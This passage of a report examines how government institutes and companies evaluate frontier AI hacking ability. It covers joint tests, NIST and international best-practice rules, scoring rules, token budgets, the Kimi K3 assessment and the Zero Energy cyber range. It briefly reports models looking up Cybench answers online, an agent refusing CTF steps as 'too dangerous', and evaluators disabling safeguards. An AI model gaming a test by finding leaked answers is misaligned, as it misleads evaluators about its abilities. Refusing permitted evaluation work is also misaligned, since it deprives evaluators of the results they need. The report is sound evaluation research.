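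A keyword search found signs of virtual machine faults in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's, which is enough to cast doubt on the ranking. Model F scored 56.5% and Model E scored 67.5%. If all the failed attempts with signs of faults had succeeded, the scores would have been about 74% and 72%, putting Model F slightly ahead. That assumption is far too generous, because the agents could still have solved the tasks in other ways and might have failed even on a perfect machine. The calculation also combines runs at different temperatures. But it shows why evaluators should check the machines before interpreting a difference of 11 percentage points.

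The search looked for phrases such as "Timeout" and "Service unavailable", which could appear when nothing important had gone wrong, and it could miss faults that produced other messages. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, describe a similar problem with refusals. They investigated unexpectedly low CTF scores and found that the agent had sometimes refused steps as "too dangerous". A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" caught some refusals but missed others, because models worded them differently.

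### Whether the institutes agreed

The three institutes ran baseline tests to make their setups consistent, but Seah and colleagues don't give separate scores for each institute, so readers can't tell how closely the results matched.

Each institute also varied different settings, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a setting from the effect of the institute that tested it. If one institute ran all the tests at high temperatures and also had less reliable machines, failures caused by the machines could look like an effect of temperature. The preferred statistical model doesn't include the institute as a variable, so it can't correct for this.

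A direct check would have been fairly simple. Each institute could have run the same model on Intercode with the baseline settings and published its score. If the true success rate is p and each institute makes n independent attempts, the standard error of the difference between two institutes is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.565 and n = 790, this is about 2.5 percentage points. A gap of more than about 5 points would therefore suggest that the two institutes' results differed for reasons other than chance. With only three sites, this check would still provide little evidence of how well an evaluator outside the group could reproduce the results.

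The 2024 maths test is still the best evidence of agreement from the three exercises. After the teams aligned their methods, the model's scores were 94.8% in the British run, 96.2% in Singapore's and 96.4% in the American one. This is encouraging, but the model answered nearly every question correctly, which left little room for the institutes to differ. The test also didn't require the model to use tools or a virtual machine.

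### What shared words can and can't fix

Clearer terms would have prevented some possible misunderstandings. Seah and colleagues use "attempts", "samples" and "epochs" for repeated tries at a task. A reader could take "10 attempts" to mean that an agent had ten chances to succeed, but the main scores are averages over ten tries. "No python tool" could suggest that the agent couldn't use Python at all. The researchers found hallucinations in 94.7% of failed attempts, but they counted any incorrect, misleading or unjustified information as a hallucination, including guessed flags. Another team using a narrower definition could report a much lower rate from the same transcripts.

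The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy would have helped less. It would label both Cybench and Intercode as CTF exercises, although Model E's success rate on one was more than six times its rate on the other. Evaluators would need to agree on the tasks themselves to remove that difference.

A benchmark's name doesn't fully specify its tasks. Besides CAISI's version of Cybench, Inspect Evals' *Cybench* lets users choose which variants of the challenges to run and what kind of isolated environment to run them in. Two institutes could therefore both report a Cybench score after giving their agents different versions.

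If institutes share the code as well, they still have to choose sampling settings, maintain the machines and decide whether agents may use the internet. The decision about internet access is particularly awkward because either choice can affect what a score means. Without access, an agent may be unable to download a file that a task requires, as happened in Task 7, but with access it may look up the answer. CAISI found that models had done this in its own Cybench tests, and that someone had also accidentally left a solution in a configuration file.

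Public tasks were convenient because every institute could run and inspect them. But they carry a risk of contamination, which Seah and colleagues don't discuss among their limitations. Contamination wouldn't necessarily distort a comparison of temperatures within one model, but it makes the comparison between the two models less reliable, since one may have seen more solutions than the other.

### The lessons that others took up

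The organisers proposed three practices:

- Try different settings on a few representative tasks before the full test.
- Set the token limit beyond the point where more tokens stop helping.
- Check that agents have everything they need to complete each task.

The institutes also stressed that evaluators should always report the number of samples and confidence intervals, because the intervals in the joint test were wide even with ten attempts per task.

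The 2026 best-practice guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives similar advice. It recommends running small trials, repeating attempts, carefully recording sampling settings and reading transcripts. The guidance excludes agentic evaluations and doesn't cite the joint exercise, so it is unclear whether the exercise directly influenced it.

The exercise's connection with the guide by Dubois and colleagues is easier to trace, because Magda Dubois and Harry Coppock of UK AISI contributed to the exercise and then helped write the guide with researchers from CAISI, METR and elsewhere. The guide sets out a procedure for reading transcripts that other evaluators can follow, from defining the question to testing whether an automated search finds what it should. Its worked example uses Cybench with ten runs and a limit of 2.5 million tokens,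 the same numbers as the exercise's baseline.

The advice to try different settings beforehand can make scores harder to compare. Even if two institutes both follow it, they may choose different settings for the same model, especially if they use different trial tasks, and so get different scores.

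## Shared rules for running and reporting evaluations

Institutes can't organise a joint test for every new model, but with less effort they can write shared rules for preparing, scoring and reporting tests, which evaluators can follow without working together. NIST published a draft of such rules in January 2026, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its own version in July. Evaluators who follow the Network's rules should make fewer mistakes and explain their methods better. They can still publish very different scores for the same model, because the rules let them choose the scoring method and the computing budget.

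### From an American draft to an international document

NIST released its draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), on 30 January and accepted comments until 31 March. The draft is for technical staff who evaluate AI systems and covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. NIST asked readers which practices were established and which were still emerging. Researchers at Princeton University replied that accuracy alone isn't enough and urged NIST to make reliability an objective too.

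The Network still linked to the draft of NIST's AI 800-2 in July, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. NIST (2026) also sought comments on AI 200-2, another draft about testing AI, until 6 October.

The Network developed its rules alongside the American ones. CAISI hosted the members and several companies in San Diego in December 2025. On 12 February 2026, the Network published eight areas of consensus, set out in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed, among other things, that evaluators should state in advance what they are evaluating for, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, check the quality of their results and report each evaluation separately. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), this consensus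 reflects many of CAISI's efforts, including the draft. CAISI also promised to keep advocating for American interests in the Network.

Few evaluators would object to such general principles, which probably made it easier for ten governments to agree on them. The members and companies didn't settle the harder questions of which measures evaluators with little money should prioritise, how much evaluators should disclose about dangerous capabilities, and how flexible a report template should be. They also asked whether every evaluation needs a risk model, meaning a theory of how the ability being measured could lead to harm.

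The Network finished its first best-practice document in time for a July meeting in Seoul, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Network wrote it for third-party evaluators, who test models built by others, and assumed they would use existing tests. The document builds on NIST's draft, with more detail on elicitation.

### The core rules

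An evaluator should begin by defining the measurement construct, the specific ability the test is meant to measure. "Hacking" is too vague. If the construct is finding vulnerabilities in web applications, a collection of CTFs that also includes cryptography will mix in a different skill, and a model could score well without being good at finding web vulnerabilities. The International Network wants evaluators to inspect the tasks themselves where possible and not just trust a benchmark's description.

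Evaluators should then keep the tasks they use for elicitation separate from the tasks they use for the final score. The Network calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 40 tasks, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each task with any of the prompts. The best of the 20 prompts will still score about 65% on average, purely by luck. An evaluator who reports that figure overstates the model's success rate by about 15 percentage points.

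To prevent this, the Network suggests three separate sets:

- 2 to 5 tasks for exploring how the model behaves
- 70–80% of the tasks for tuning prompts and settings
- 20–30% of the tasks for the final score, which the evaluator doesn't look at during tuning

These proportions are a rule of thumb that suits large sets of questions better than cyber tests. A collection the size of Cybench (40 tasks) would leave only 8 to 12 for the final score. With 10 tasks, solving one more raises the score by 10 percentage points. An evaluator with so few private tasks might do better to tune on similar public ones and save all the private tasks for the final score.

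The evaluator should also record every setting that could affect the result, including the exact model version, the temperature, the reasoning effort and the version of the test code. For open-weight models, the record should also name the company that runs the model, because some providers store the parameters less precisely to save memory or limit how much text the model can take in. The Network advises evaluators to check that early results roughly match published scores and to investigate large differences. This is a good way to catch a badly configured model, though a difference could also mean that the published score was too high.

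Evaluators should state whether safeguards were on and describe any jailbreaks they used and their effects, so that readers can tell whether a model was unable to do a task or refused to do it.

### Repeated trials, uncertainty and logs

Models don't give the same answer every time, even at a temperature of zero, so the Network recommends several trials per task and a measure of uncertainty with every result. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's industry department (ISED) that accompanies the Network's document, gives an example. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. Another model that answers 87 correctly may therefore be no better.

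Checking whether the intervals overlap is only a rough test. If both models answered the same questions, the evaluator can make a more sensitive comparison, question by question. Suppose the second model got everything right that the first did, plus four more. If the models were equally good, there would still be a one in eight chance that all four differences favored the same model, so even this comparison would give only weak evidence that the second model is better.

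More trials can't remove all of the uncertainty. Repeating a task a hundred times shows very precisely how often the model solves that task, but only additional tasks can show how well it does on others of the same kind. An evaluator who reports a narrow interval should say whether it applies only to the tasks tested or also to similar ones. NIST's statistical report AI 800-3, published in February 2026, used results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks to show that generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Repetition also costs money, and UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise or stable.

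Evaluators should keep complete logs of what the model received and did. They should also keep the logs of any language model that graded the answers, and check a sample of its grades against human judgements. A summary score can hide serious faults. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faulty agent tools, which have little to do with a model's ability. Logs also let evaluators look for cheating.

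### Comparable scoring and comparable prompting

The Network always requires models to be scored the same way, but prompts and settings depend on the purpose of the evaluation. A company that will give every model the same instructions should test them all with those instructions, while an institute that wants to know the worst an attacker could do should look for the best prompt for each model.

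This is a sensible distinction, but tailoring the prompts makes models harder to compare. If an evaluator spends a week on one model and a day on another, part of the difference in the models' scores will come from the evaluator's effort. The Network asks evaluators to document each change they try, so a careful reader could spot the imbalance, but it doesn't say how much effort is enough.

The scoring rule can matter even more than the prompt. Take an invented model that attempts 40 hacking tasks. It solves 20 of them with probability 0.9 per attempt and the other 20 with probability 0.2, and all attempts are independent. Its expected score on one attempt per task is

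(20 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.2) / 40 = 55%

Under pass@10, which counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, the model will almost certainly solve every easy task, and its chance of solving a given hard task is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Its expected score rises to about 95%.

Evaluators could also require success on most or all attempts. The last column of the table shows what happens if they drop five of the hard tasks, perhaps because the virtual machines don't work.

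| What counts as success | All 40 tasks | Without five hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All ten attempts succeed | 17% | 20% |
| At least five of nine attempts succeed | 51% | 58% |
| Average over attempts | 55% | 60% |
| At least one of ten attempts succeeds | 95% | 95% |

All of these scores describe the same model. The 95% is relevant to an attacker who can retry unnoticed. The 17% is more relevant to a company that wants to rely on the model every time, which is close to what the Princeton researchers asked NIST to consider. Dropping five tasks raises the average from 55% to 60%, which a reader who didn't know about the change could mistake for progress.

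The Network tells evaluators to choose the scoring rule that fits the construct and to document it. Two evaluators could both do this and publish scores of 17% and 95%. The Network requires identical scoring only within a comparison, which doesn't help a reader who puts two organisations' reports side by side. If evaluators published the number of successes and attempts for each task, anyone could calculate most of these scores, and the tasks could stay secret.

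### How much computing to allow

The number of attempts is part of the scoring rule and also affects how much computing the model gets. Ten attempts with 2.5 million tokens each can use as much as one attempt with 25 million. UK AISI describes these as two ways of using the same token budget. One long attempt gives an agent time to explore and fix its mistakes, while several short ones increase the chance that at least one succeeds.

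UK AISI's work on cyber tasks shows why a report should include the token budget. In tests with Irregular, UK AISI found that success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. In their example, a model goes from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million, a gain of between five and six points per doubling. Getting from 30% to about 35% would then take another 50 million tokens per attempt. An evaluator who stops at 50 million may be a long way from the model's limit, but each further gain of that size would take twice as many extra tokens as the last.

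The costs were still modest in March 2026, when an average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost UK AISI about $10 and every run cost less than $60. At that price, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model. A government institute can easily afford this, though a small evaluator that tests many models might not be able to. Harder tasks will also cost more. Across 78 CTFs and 211 software tasks, UK AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A task that takes a person an hour needs millions of tokens, and a week's work needs billions.

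Irregular suggests choosing a budget by looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is lowest somewhere between a very low budget, where the model rarely succeeds, and a very high one, where the evaluator pays for many attempts that have already gone wrong.

The budget with the lowest cost per success shows what an attack might cost, but it can understate what a model can do. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time at $2 per attempt and 40% of the time at $10. Each success costs $10 with the smaller budget and $25 with the larger one. An evaluator who chose the smaller budget would miss half of the successes, while a well-funded attacker might pay the extra $15 for each success.

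Fixing one budget for everyone would make results comparable for a while, but it would then start to underestimate newer models, which gain more from extra tokens. UK AISI now tests models with several budgets and is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it defines by checking whether harder tasks still become solvable as the budget grows. In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) similarly proposes that the raw score is fine if extra spending hardly changes it, but that the metric has to take spending into account if the score changes a lot. The Network's document mentions this only briefly and refers readers to UK AISI's research, because the Network considers the issue more relevant to agents.

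### What the Network left out

The document covers tests in which a model answers questions and its answers are graded by software, often another language model. The Network excluded several other kinds of test, including tests of agents, tests of safeguards and uplift studies. It notes that many of the document's practices also apply to agents, but that agents raise further questions about scaffolds and isolated test environments.

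These exclusions matter a great deal for cyber evaluation because CTFs and cyber ranges normally test agents, most company thresholds refer to uplift, and a developer that has already found a model dangerous needs to know whether its safeguards work. Of the methods in the Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy, only knowledge benchmarks fall fully within the document's scope, and they give the weakest evidence of what a model could do in an attack. The Network also left out how to build a test and how to interpret its results, so an institute that writes its own hacking tasks gets no advice on making them realistic, and a company gets none on deciding whether a score crosses a threshold.

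Starting with the simpler tests was still reasonable, because new evaluators are likely to run automated question-and-answer tests early on, and the Network points to existing guidance on evaluating agents from NIST, METR and others. After the Seoul meeting, AISI announced that the members would work on further best practices, particularly for agents.

The document also shows how hard it is to standardise vocabulary. The Network concedes in a footnote that others use "evaluation" and "benchmark" differently, and its own usage is inconsistent, as it tells evaluators to select "evaluations" by surveying public "benchmarks". These differences in usage can affect how people apply the rules. In February the members agreed that evaluators should report each evaluation separately. If "evaluation" means a set of tasks, a company that ran five sets should describe the elicitation for each, but if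 it means the whole activity, one description might seem enough.

### What evaluators should publish

Canada's guidance addresses how much evaluators should disclose, one of the questions the members had left open in February. ISED recommends being as transparent as possible by default. At a minimum, evaluators should explain the test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, and the limits of the results. They should also disclose conflicts of interest, such as a commercial relationship with the developer.

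ISED would withhold data that could help someone cause harm, insights from attacks on a model's safeguards, and test questions that could end up in training data. Hacking tasks can belong to both the first and last of these categories. For sensitive tests, ISED suggests that evaluators publish how they created and checked the tasks, along with general information about them and perhaps invented examples. Evaluators could give more detail to governments and other trusted bodies, and tell the developer about specific vulnerabilities.

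This arrangement would let a few trusted evaluators repeat a test, while everyone else would have to rely on a description. ISED thinks that holding back a small part of a benchmark isn't enough, because developers can use the published part to generate similar training material. Evaluators would have to withhold a large share, but they disagree about how much. The more they withhold, the fewer people can check for mistakes such as the misnamed file in the 2025 joint test.

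McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a more detailed reporting standard for chemistry and biology evaluations, with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. Its checklist covers the relevance of the threat, how the test works, elicitation, the model's performance, a baseline for comparison (usually people) and the interpretation of the results. Readers can use it to grade a developer's report.

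Several of the questions go beyond ordinary good practice. A report should specify which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, which makes it harder for a developer to change these criteria after seeing the score. It should also describe any notable disagreement about what the results mean and state how much time people had to interpret them before the model's release. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that when a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer show it to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

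STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test could get full marks if the developer described it completely. Good descriptions still matter, because developers sometimes change a test without explaining how. OpenAI, for example, replaced the multiple-choice questions in a biology benchmark with open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but the score wasn't comparable with scores on the original.

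Version 1 of STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be relatively easy to extend to cybersecurity. Most of the questions would work unchanged. A cyber version would also need questions about details that hardly matter in a question-and-answer test, such as the token budget, the agent's tools, whether it had internet access and whether it found a shortcut to the flag.

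### How much access an evaluator gets

Even a complete report can't make up for an evaluator's lack of access to the model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose describing access by what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

Under black-box access, evaluators can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access lets them see some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to different tokens. White-box access opens up the whole model and lets them train it further. Charnock and colleagues combine these with the amount of information into three levels:

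- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might be enough for a minor update.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for models that are much more capable than their predecessors.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases where a decision to release the model depends on the results.

Evaluators with more access can often elicit more from a model and are less likely to mistake a refusal for inability. Time also matters. UK AISI and the testing organisation Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team with so little time may have to choose between tuning its prompts and repeating its trials, although the Network recommends both. Deep access for two days and shallow access for a month have different weaknesses, so evaluators should report all three aspects, not just a level.

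Developers may limit access because an evaluator could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and because supervising outsiders takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can probably manage these risks with measures other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and records of who looked at what.

UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, so its access still depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, described reports that both companies would keep new models from the institute, which would have been Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The institute has since published cyber tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so testing didn't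 stop altogether. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British policy.

### Routes to binding rules

The European Union has gone furthest towards making such practices compulsory. Its AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet the Act's safety and security duties. The Code's chairs call it a voluntary tool in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, but a company that doesn't sign it must still comply with the Act. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter applies only to the few developers whose models the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

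The International Network notes that Appendix 3 of the chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means, roughly, that the result is sound within the test itself and doesn't come from a broken machine or a leaked answer. External validity means that the result carries over to the real world. Reproducibility means that someone who repeats the test in the same way gets much the same result.

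External validity is probably the hardest property of a cyber evaluation to show, because test networks usually lack active defenders. Reproducibility is easier if the developer records its settings and keeps the model version and the tasks. But two developers could each run a valid and reproducible test and still get results that aren't comparable, for instance because one counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded and the other took the average.

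The Code also requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues complain that it doesn't explain what "appropriate" means. They think their three levels match the standards the Code mentions, with AL1 as current "best practice", AL2 as "the state of the art" and AL3 as "more innovative", though they expect these standards to change. The Code could still influence companies outside Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the Code might indicate which norms would shape expectations worldwide.

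Britain is taking a less demanding approach. On 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a plan for developing technical practices with companies and other governments, after the Prime Minister committed the country to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. According to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the results could later inform formal technical standards, but it isn't seeking to mandate anything. The plan covers much more than measurement and also responds to risks that now appear while companies are still developing a model.

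This gradual route lets companies and evaluators try out a practice before a standards body writes it down. That body would have to choose its requirements carefully, because a fixed token budget could be too small for the newest models within a year. Requiring evaluators to disclose the budget, the number of attempts and the scoring rule would remain useful as models improve.

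## Shared tests that models outgrow: Kimi K3 and the Zero Energy range

Written rules leave evaluators many choices, but most of the resulting differences disappear when evaluators run one test together. In July 2026 the British and American institutes did this with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and could say fairly precisely how far it trailed the best American models. Such a comparison works only while the test is neither too easy nor too hard for the models, which in 2026 was often just a few months.

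### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a preliminary assessment of the model on 23 July, based on two tests.

The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. The lowest milestones include making the program crash, and the highest is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The second was The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

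The institutes compared Kimi K3 with the leading American closed models and with GLM-5.2, which was the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks in June. The decimals in the ExploitBench scores below are from the institutes' chart, as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Result | Leading American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
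| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20. On the range, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Its other nine attempts must have ended around step 15 on average. The two most reliable models in earlier tests had completed the range in six and seven of ten attempts.

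The institutes give 95% confidence intervals for the ExploitBench scores. As a rough check, a score of 32% on 41 tasks has a margin of at most about 14 percentage points either way. The gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is far too large to be due to chance. Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain, although it also got further on the range. The comparison of completed attacks is based on only ten attempts per model. If two models were equally good, a gap as large as one success against seven would occur about 2% of the time, and one against six about 6%.

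The institutes also placed Kimi K3 on a scale that combines results from several benchmarks. A model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the lower model has an even chance, the higher one has about a 91% chance. Kimi K3's position is less certain than the other models' because it is based only on ExploitBench, while theirs draw on more kinds of hacking. The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited the institutes to a few tests, and only ExploitBench counted towards the scale. If Kimi K3 is unusually bad at exploiting V8, its position is too low, and a confidence interval based on 41 similar tasks may not cover that error.

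All of these results measure capability. The institutes turned off the American models' system-level safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. Ordinary users get the American models with those safeguards on, so an attacker without special access might get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is clearly less capable at hacking.

Either institute could have run ExploitBench alone. Working together let them combine UK AISI's range with a scale that appears in charts credited to CAISI, and let two governments give the same account of a foreign model a week after its release. Publishing jointly with UK AISI probably made the finding more credible, since CAISI has promised to advocate for American interests and the finding is favorable to American companies. But the assessment contains a single set of results, so it shows that the institutes agreed on what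 to report. Two separate measurements that matched would have been stronger evidence.

### How quickly the tests ran out

ExploitBench soon stopped separating the best models. In July the leading American models averaged 76%, and by early September OpenAI had reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran that test itself, so part of the increase may come from better elicitation.

The same model scored 39% on the version that OpenAI built from newly disclosed vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have remembered some solutions to the original tasks, or the new vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, but the two scores alone can't show which. The scores can also be confused because both tests have the same name. The security company MindFort, in *How good is GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity*, describes the 100% score on the original test as a score on 20 vulnerabilities,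 which is the size of OpenAI's new version. A reader who relied on that description would think GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on the new version instead of 39%.

The top score on Cybench, which three members of the Frontier Model Forum cite, had already reached the maximum. In the 2025 joint test, the two open models succeeded in only about a tenth of their attempts at its tasks, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has since solved the benchmark completely.

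David Slater of Armadin told Axios that his company's agents, with extra training and human expertise, had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By the end of 2025 Armadin considered public benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Calling them useless goes too far. *FrontierCyber*, by the testing company Irregular, points out that saturated tests can still confirm that a model has reached a certain level, compare smaller models and show when a new version has got worse.

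The Last Ones still has some use as a test. UK AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. UK AISI also reported that a newer version of that model later completed it in six of ten attempts, and became the first to complete its other range at the time, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones. It was getting easy for the best models, but it still showed a clear difference between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, mainly because the institutes counted the steps each model completed as well as completed attacks.

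Saturation also makes forecasts less reliable. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did so well on UK AISI's narrower tasks that estimates of their abilities became very uncertain, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Evaluators can roughly locate a model's limit only if it fails enough tasks. A model that fails none could be slightly or far more capable than the hardest task requires.

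### A harder range, solved at the first attempt

UK AISI needed harder ranges, so it spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

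The main difference from the earlier ranges is that UK AISI didn't plant a route for the attacker. It also added defences. The network has three separately managed parts, for corporate systems, administration and research. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the computers looks for malicious activity. The agents began with a connection to the network but no login details. They had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part, and UK AISI told them nothing about how.

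| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an infrastructure fault. If UK AISI had counted it as a failure, the model's success rate would have been 92%. Whether it counts makes little difference here, since even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. The range can't show which Astra model succeeds more reliably, but it does show that GPT-6.2 Astra is faster and cheaper. Headlines mostly cited its best run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

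UK AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the agents had no internet access.

A network configuration error made the range easier than UK AISI intended, because it let the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The agents had no passwords, but in effect they started as intruders already inside the network. The result is good evidence that the Astra models can take over a fairly well-defended network from inside, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

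The range was easier to attack than a well-run company's network in other ways too. No people or AI systems responded to alarms. UK AISI turned off a set of Windows protections that didn't work well on its simulated machines, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. Including some of these would have made the attack harder but also given the agents more ways in, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

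UK AISI was most struck that the models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the defended services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. None of AISI's earlier ranges had produced this behaviour. The models can't have remembered a solution to the range as a whole, because Zero Energy had no planted route and no model had attempted it before.

UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last "a lot longer". UK AISI treats the result as a lower bound on what the models can do, and thinks bigger budgets, better scaffolds or a human guide could improve it. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. UK AISI also says it can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

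### Keeping a test or replacing it

Evaluators can compare this year's models with last year's by reusing a test, but the test eventually saturates. A new test then separates the strongest models, though older models have no scores on it. Zero Energy, for example, shows a wide gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models, but doesn't show how that progress compares with the progress from earlier models to Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones.

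The time it takes to build a test makes this worse. If UK AISI spends five months building a range, the length of the tasks models can handle will about double in that time, at the pace the institute estimated in February. Designers therefore have to build tests for models much more capable than today's. But if a test is too hard, every model fails, and it can't distinguish between them either.

Different measures can keep a test useful a little longer. Counting completed steps helps compare models too weak to finish, and measuring time or cost helps compare models that always finish. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra's. But speed also depends on the computers that run the model, and cost depends on the price its developer charges, so a price cut would make a model look more capable without changing what it can do.

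Counting steps is also a problem on a range without a planted route, because agents may take very different paths, so there is no fixed list of steps to count. UK AISI knows that The Last Ones has 32 steps because it designed the route.

### Testing on real systems

Irregular responds to this problem by testing models on real systems, where new software keeps replacing what models have already beaten. In FrontierCyber, which it released in June 2026, agents try to attack real phones, databases, browsers and other software. Irregular doesn't plant vulnerabilities or tell the agents where to look.

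To keep the test repeatable, Irregular fixes three things for each challenge:

- the environment, such as a particular phone with particular apps
- the objective, such as reading the phone's contacts
- the configuration, which covers the agent's starting position, tools, information and budget

An agent proves that it succeeded by finding a hidden flag or similar value that it can reach only by achieving the objective. Irregular also looks for partial progress. For example, it installs an app with an unusual name on a phone and gives the agent access only through the browser. A browser has no legitimate way to learn which apps are installed. If the app's name appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent has probably found a real flaw, even if it never reaches the objective.

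Nobody knows the solutions to these challenges in advance, so Irregular has to predict how hard they are from features such as the complexity of the system and how closely researchers have already examined it. It sorts the challenges into four bands, from Easy to Elite, and later compares its predictions with the models' results. The ratings therefore depend partly on judgement and partly on the models under test. Irregular recommends looking at results across the whole suite, where a few wrong predictions matter less.

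Tests on real systems give stronger evidence of danger than puzzles do, but their results still depend on the conditions the evaluator chose. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and exploited it to run code. But Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox, which a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape.

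FrontierCyber is less useful for measuring progress over time. Irregular calls each dated version of the benchmark a snapshot, and warns that models are comparable only if they are tested on the same snapshot at the same time. A model tested in September might know about a vulnerability that researchers published in July, so the same challenge would be easier than it was in June. Irregular also reports the new vulnerabilities that models find to the software's makers, and once the makers have fixed and described a flaw, finding it again no longer counts as a discovery. To measure progress, an evaluator would have to retest older models every time.

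British government staff have also used frontier AI at weekly events to scan public government code repositories for unknown vulnerabilities. *When AI leaves the lab* explains that they did this because a high benchmark score "does not necessarily translate" into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities. These events are a good way to find out whether a model is useful, but they don't rank models reliably because the number of flaws found also depends on the code, the tools and the people taking part.

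### Keeping the tasks private

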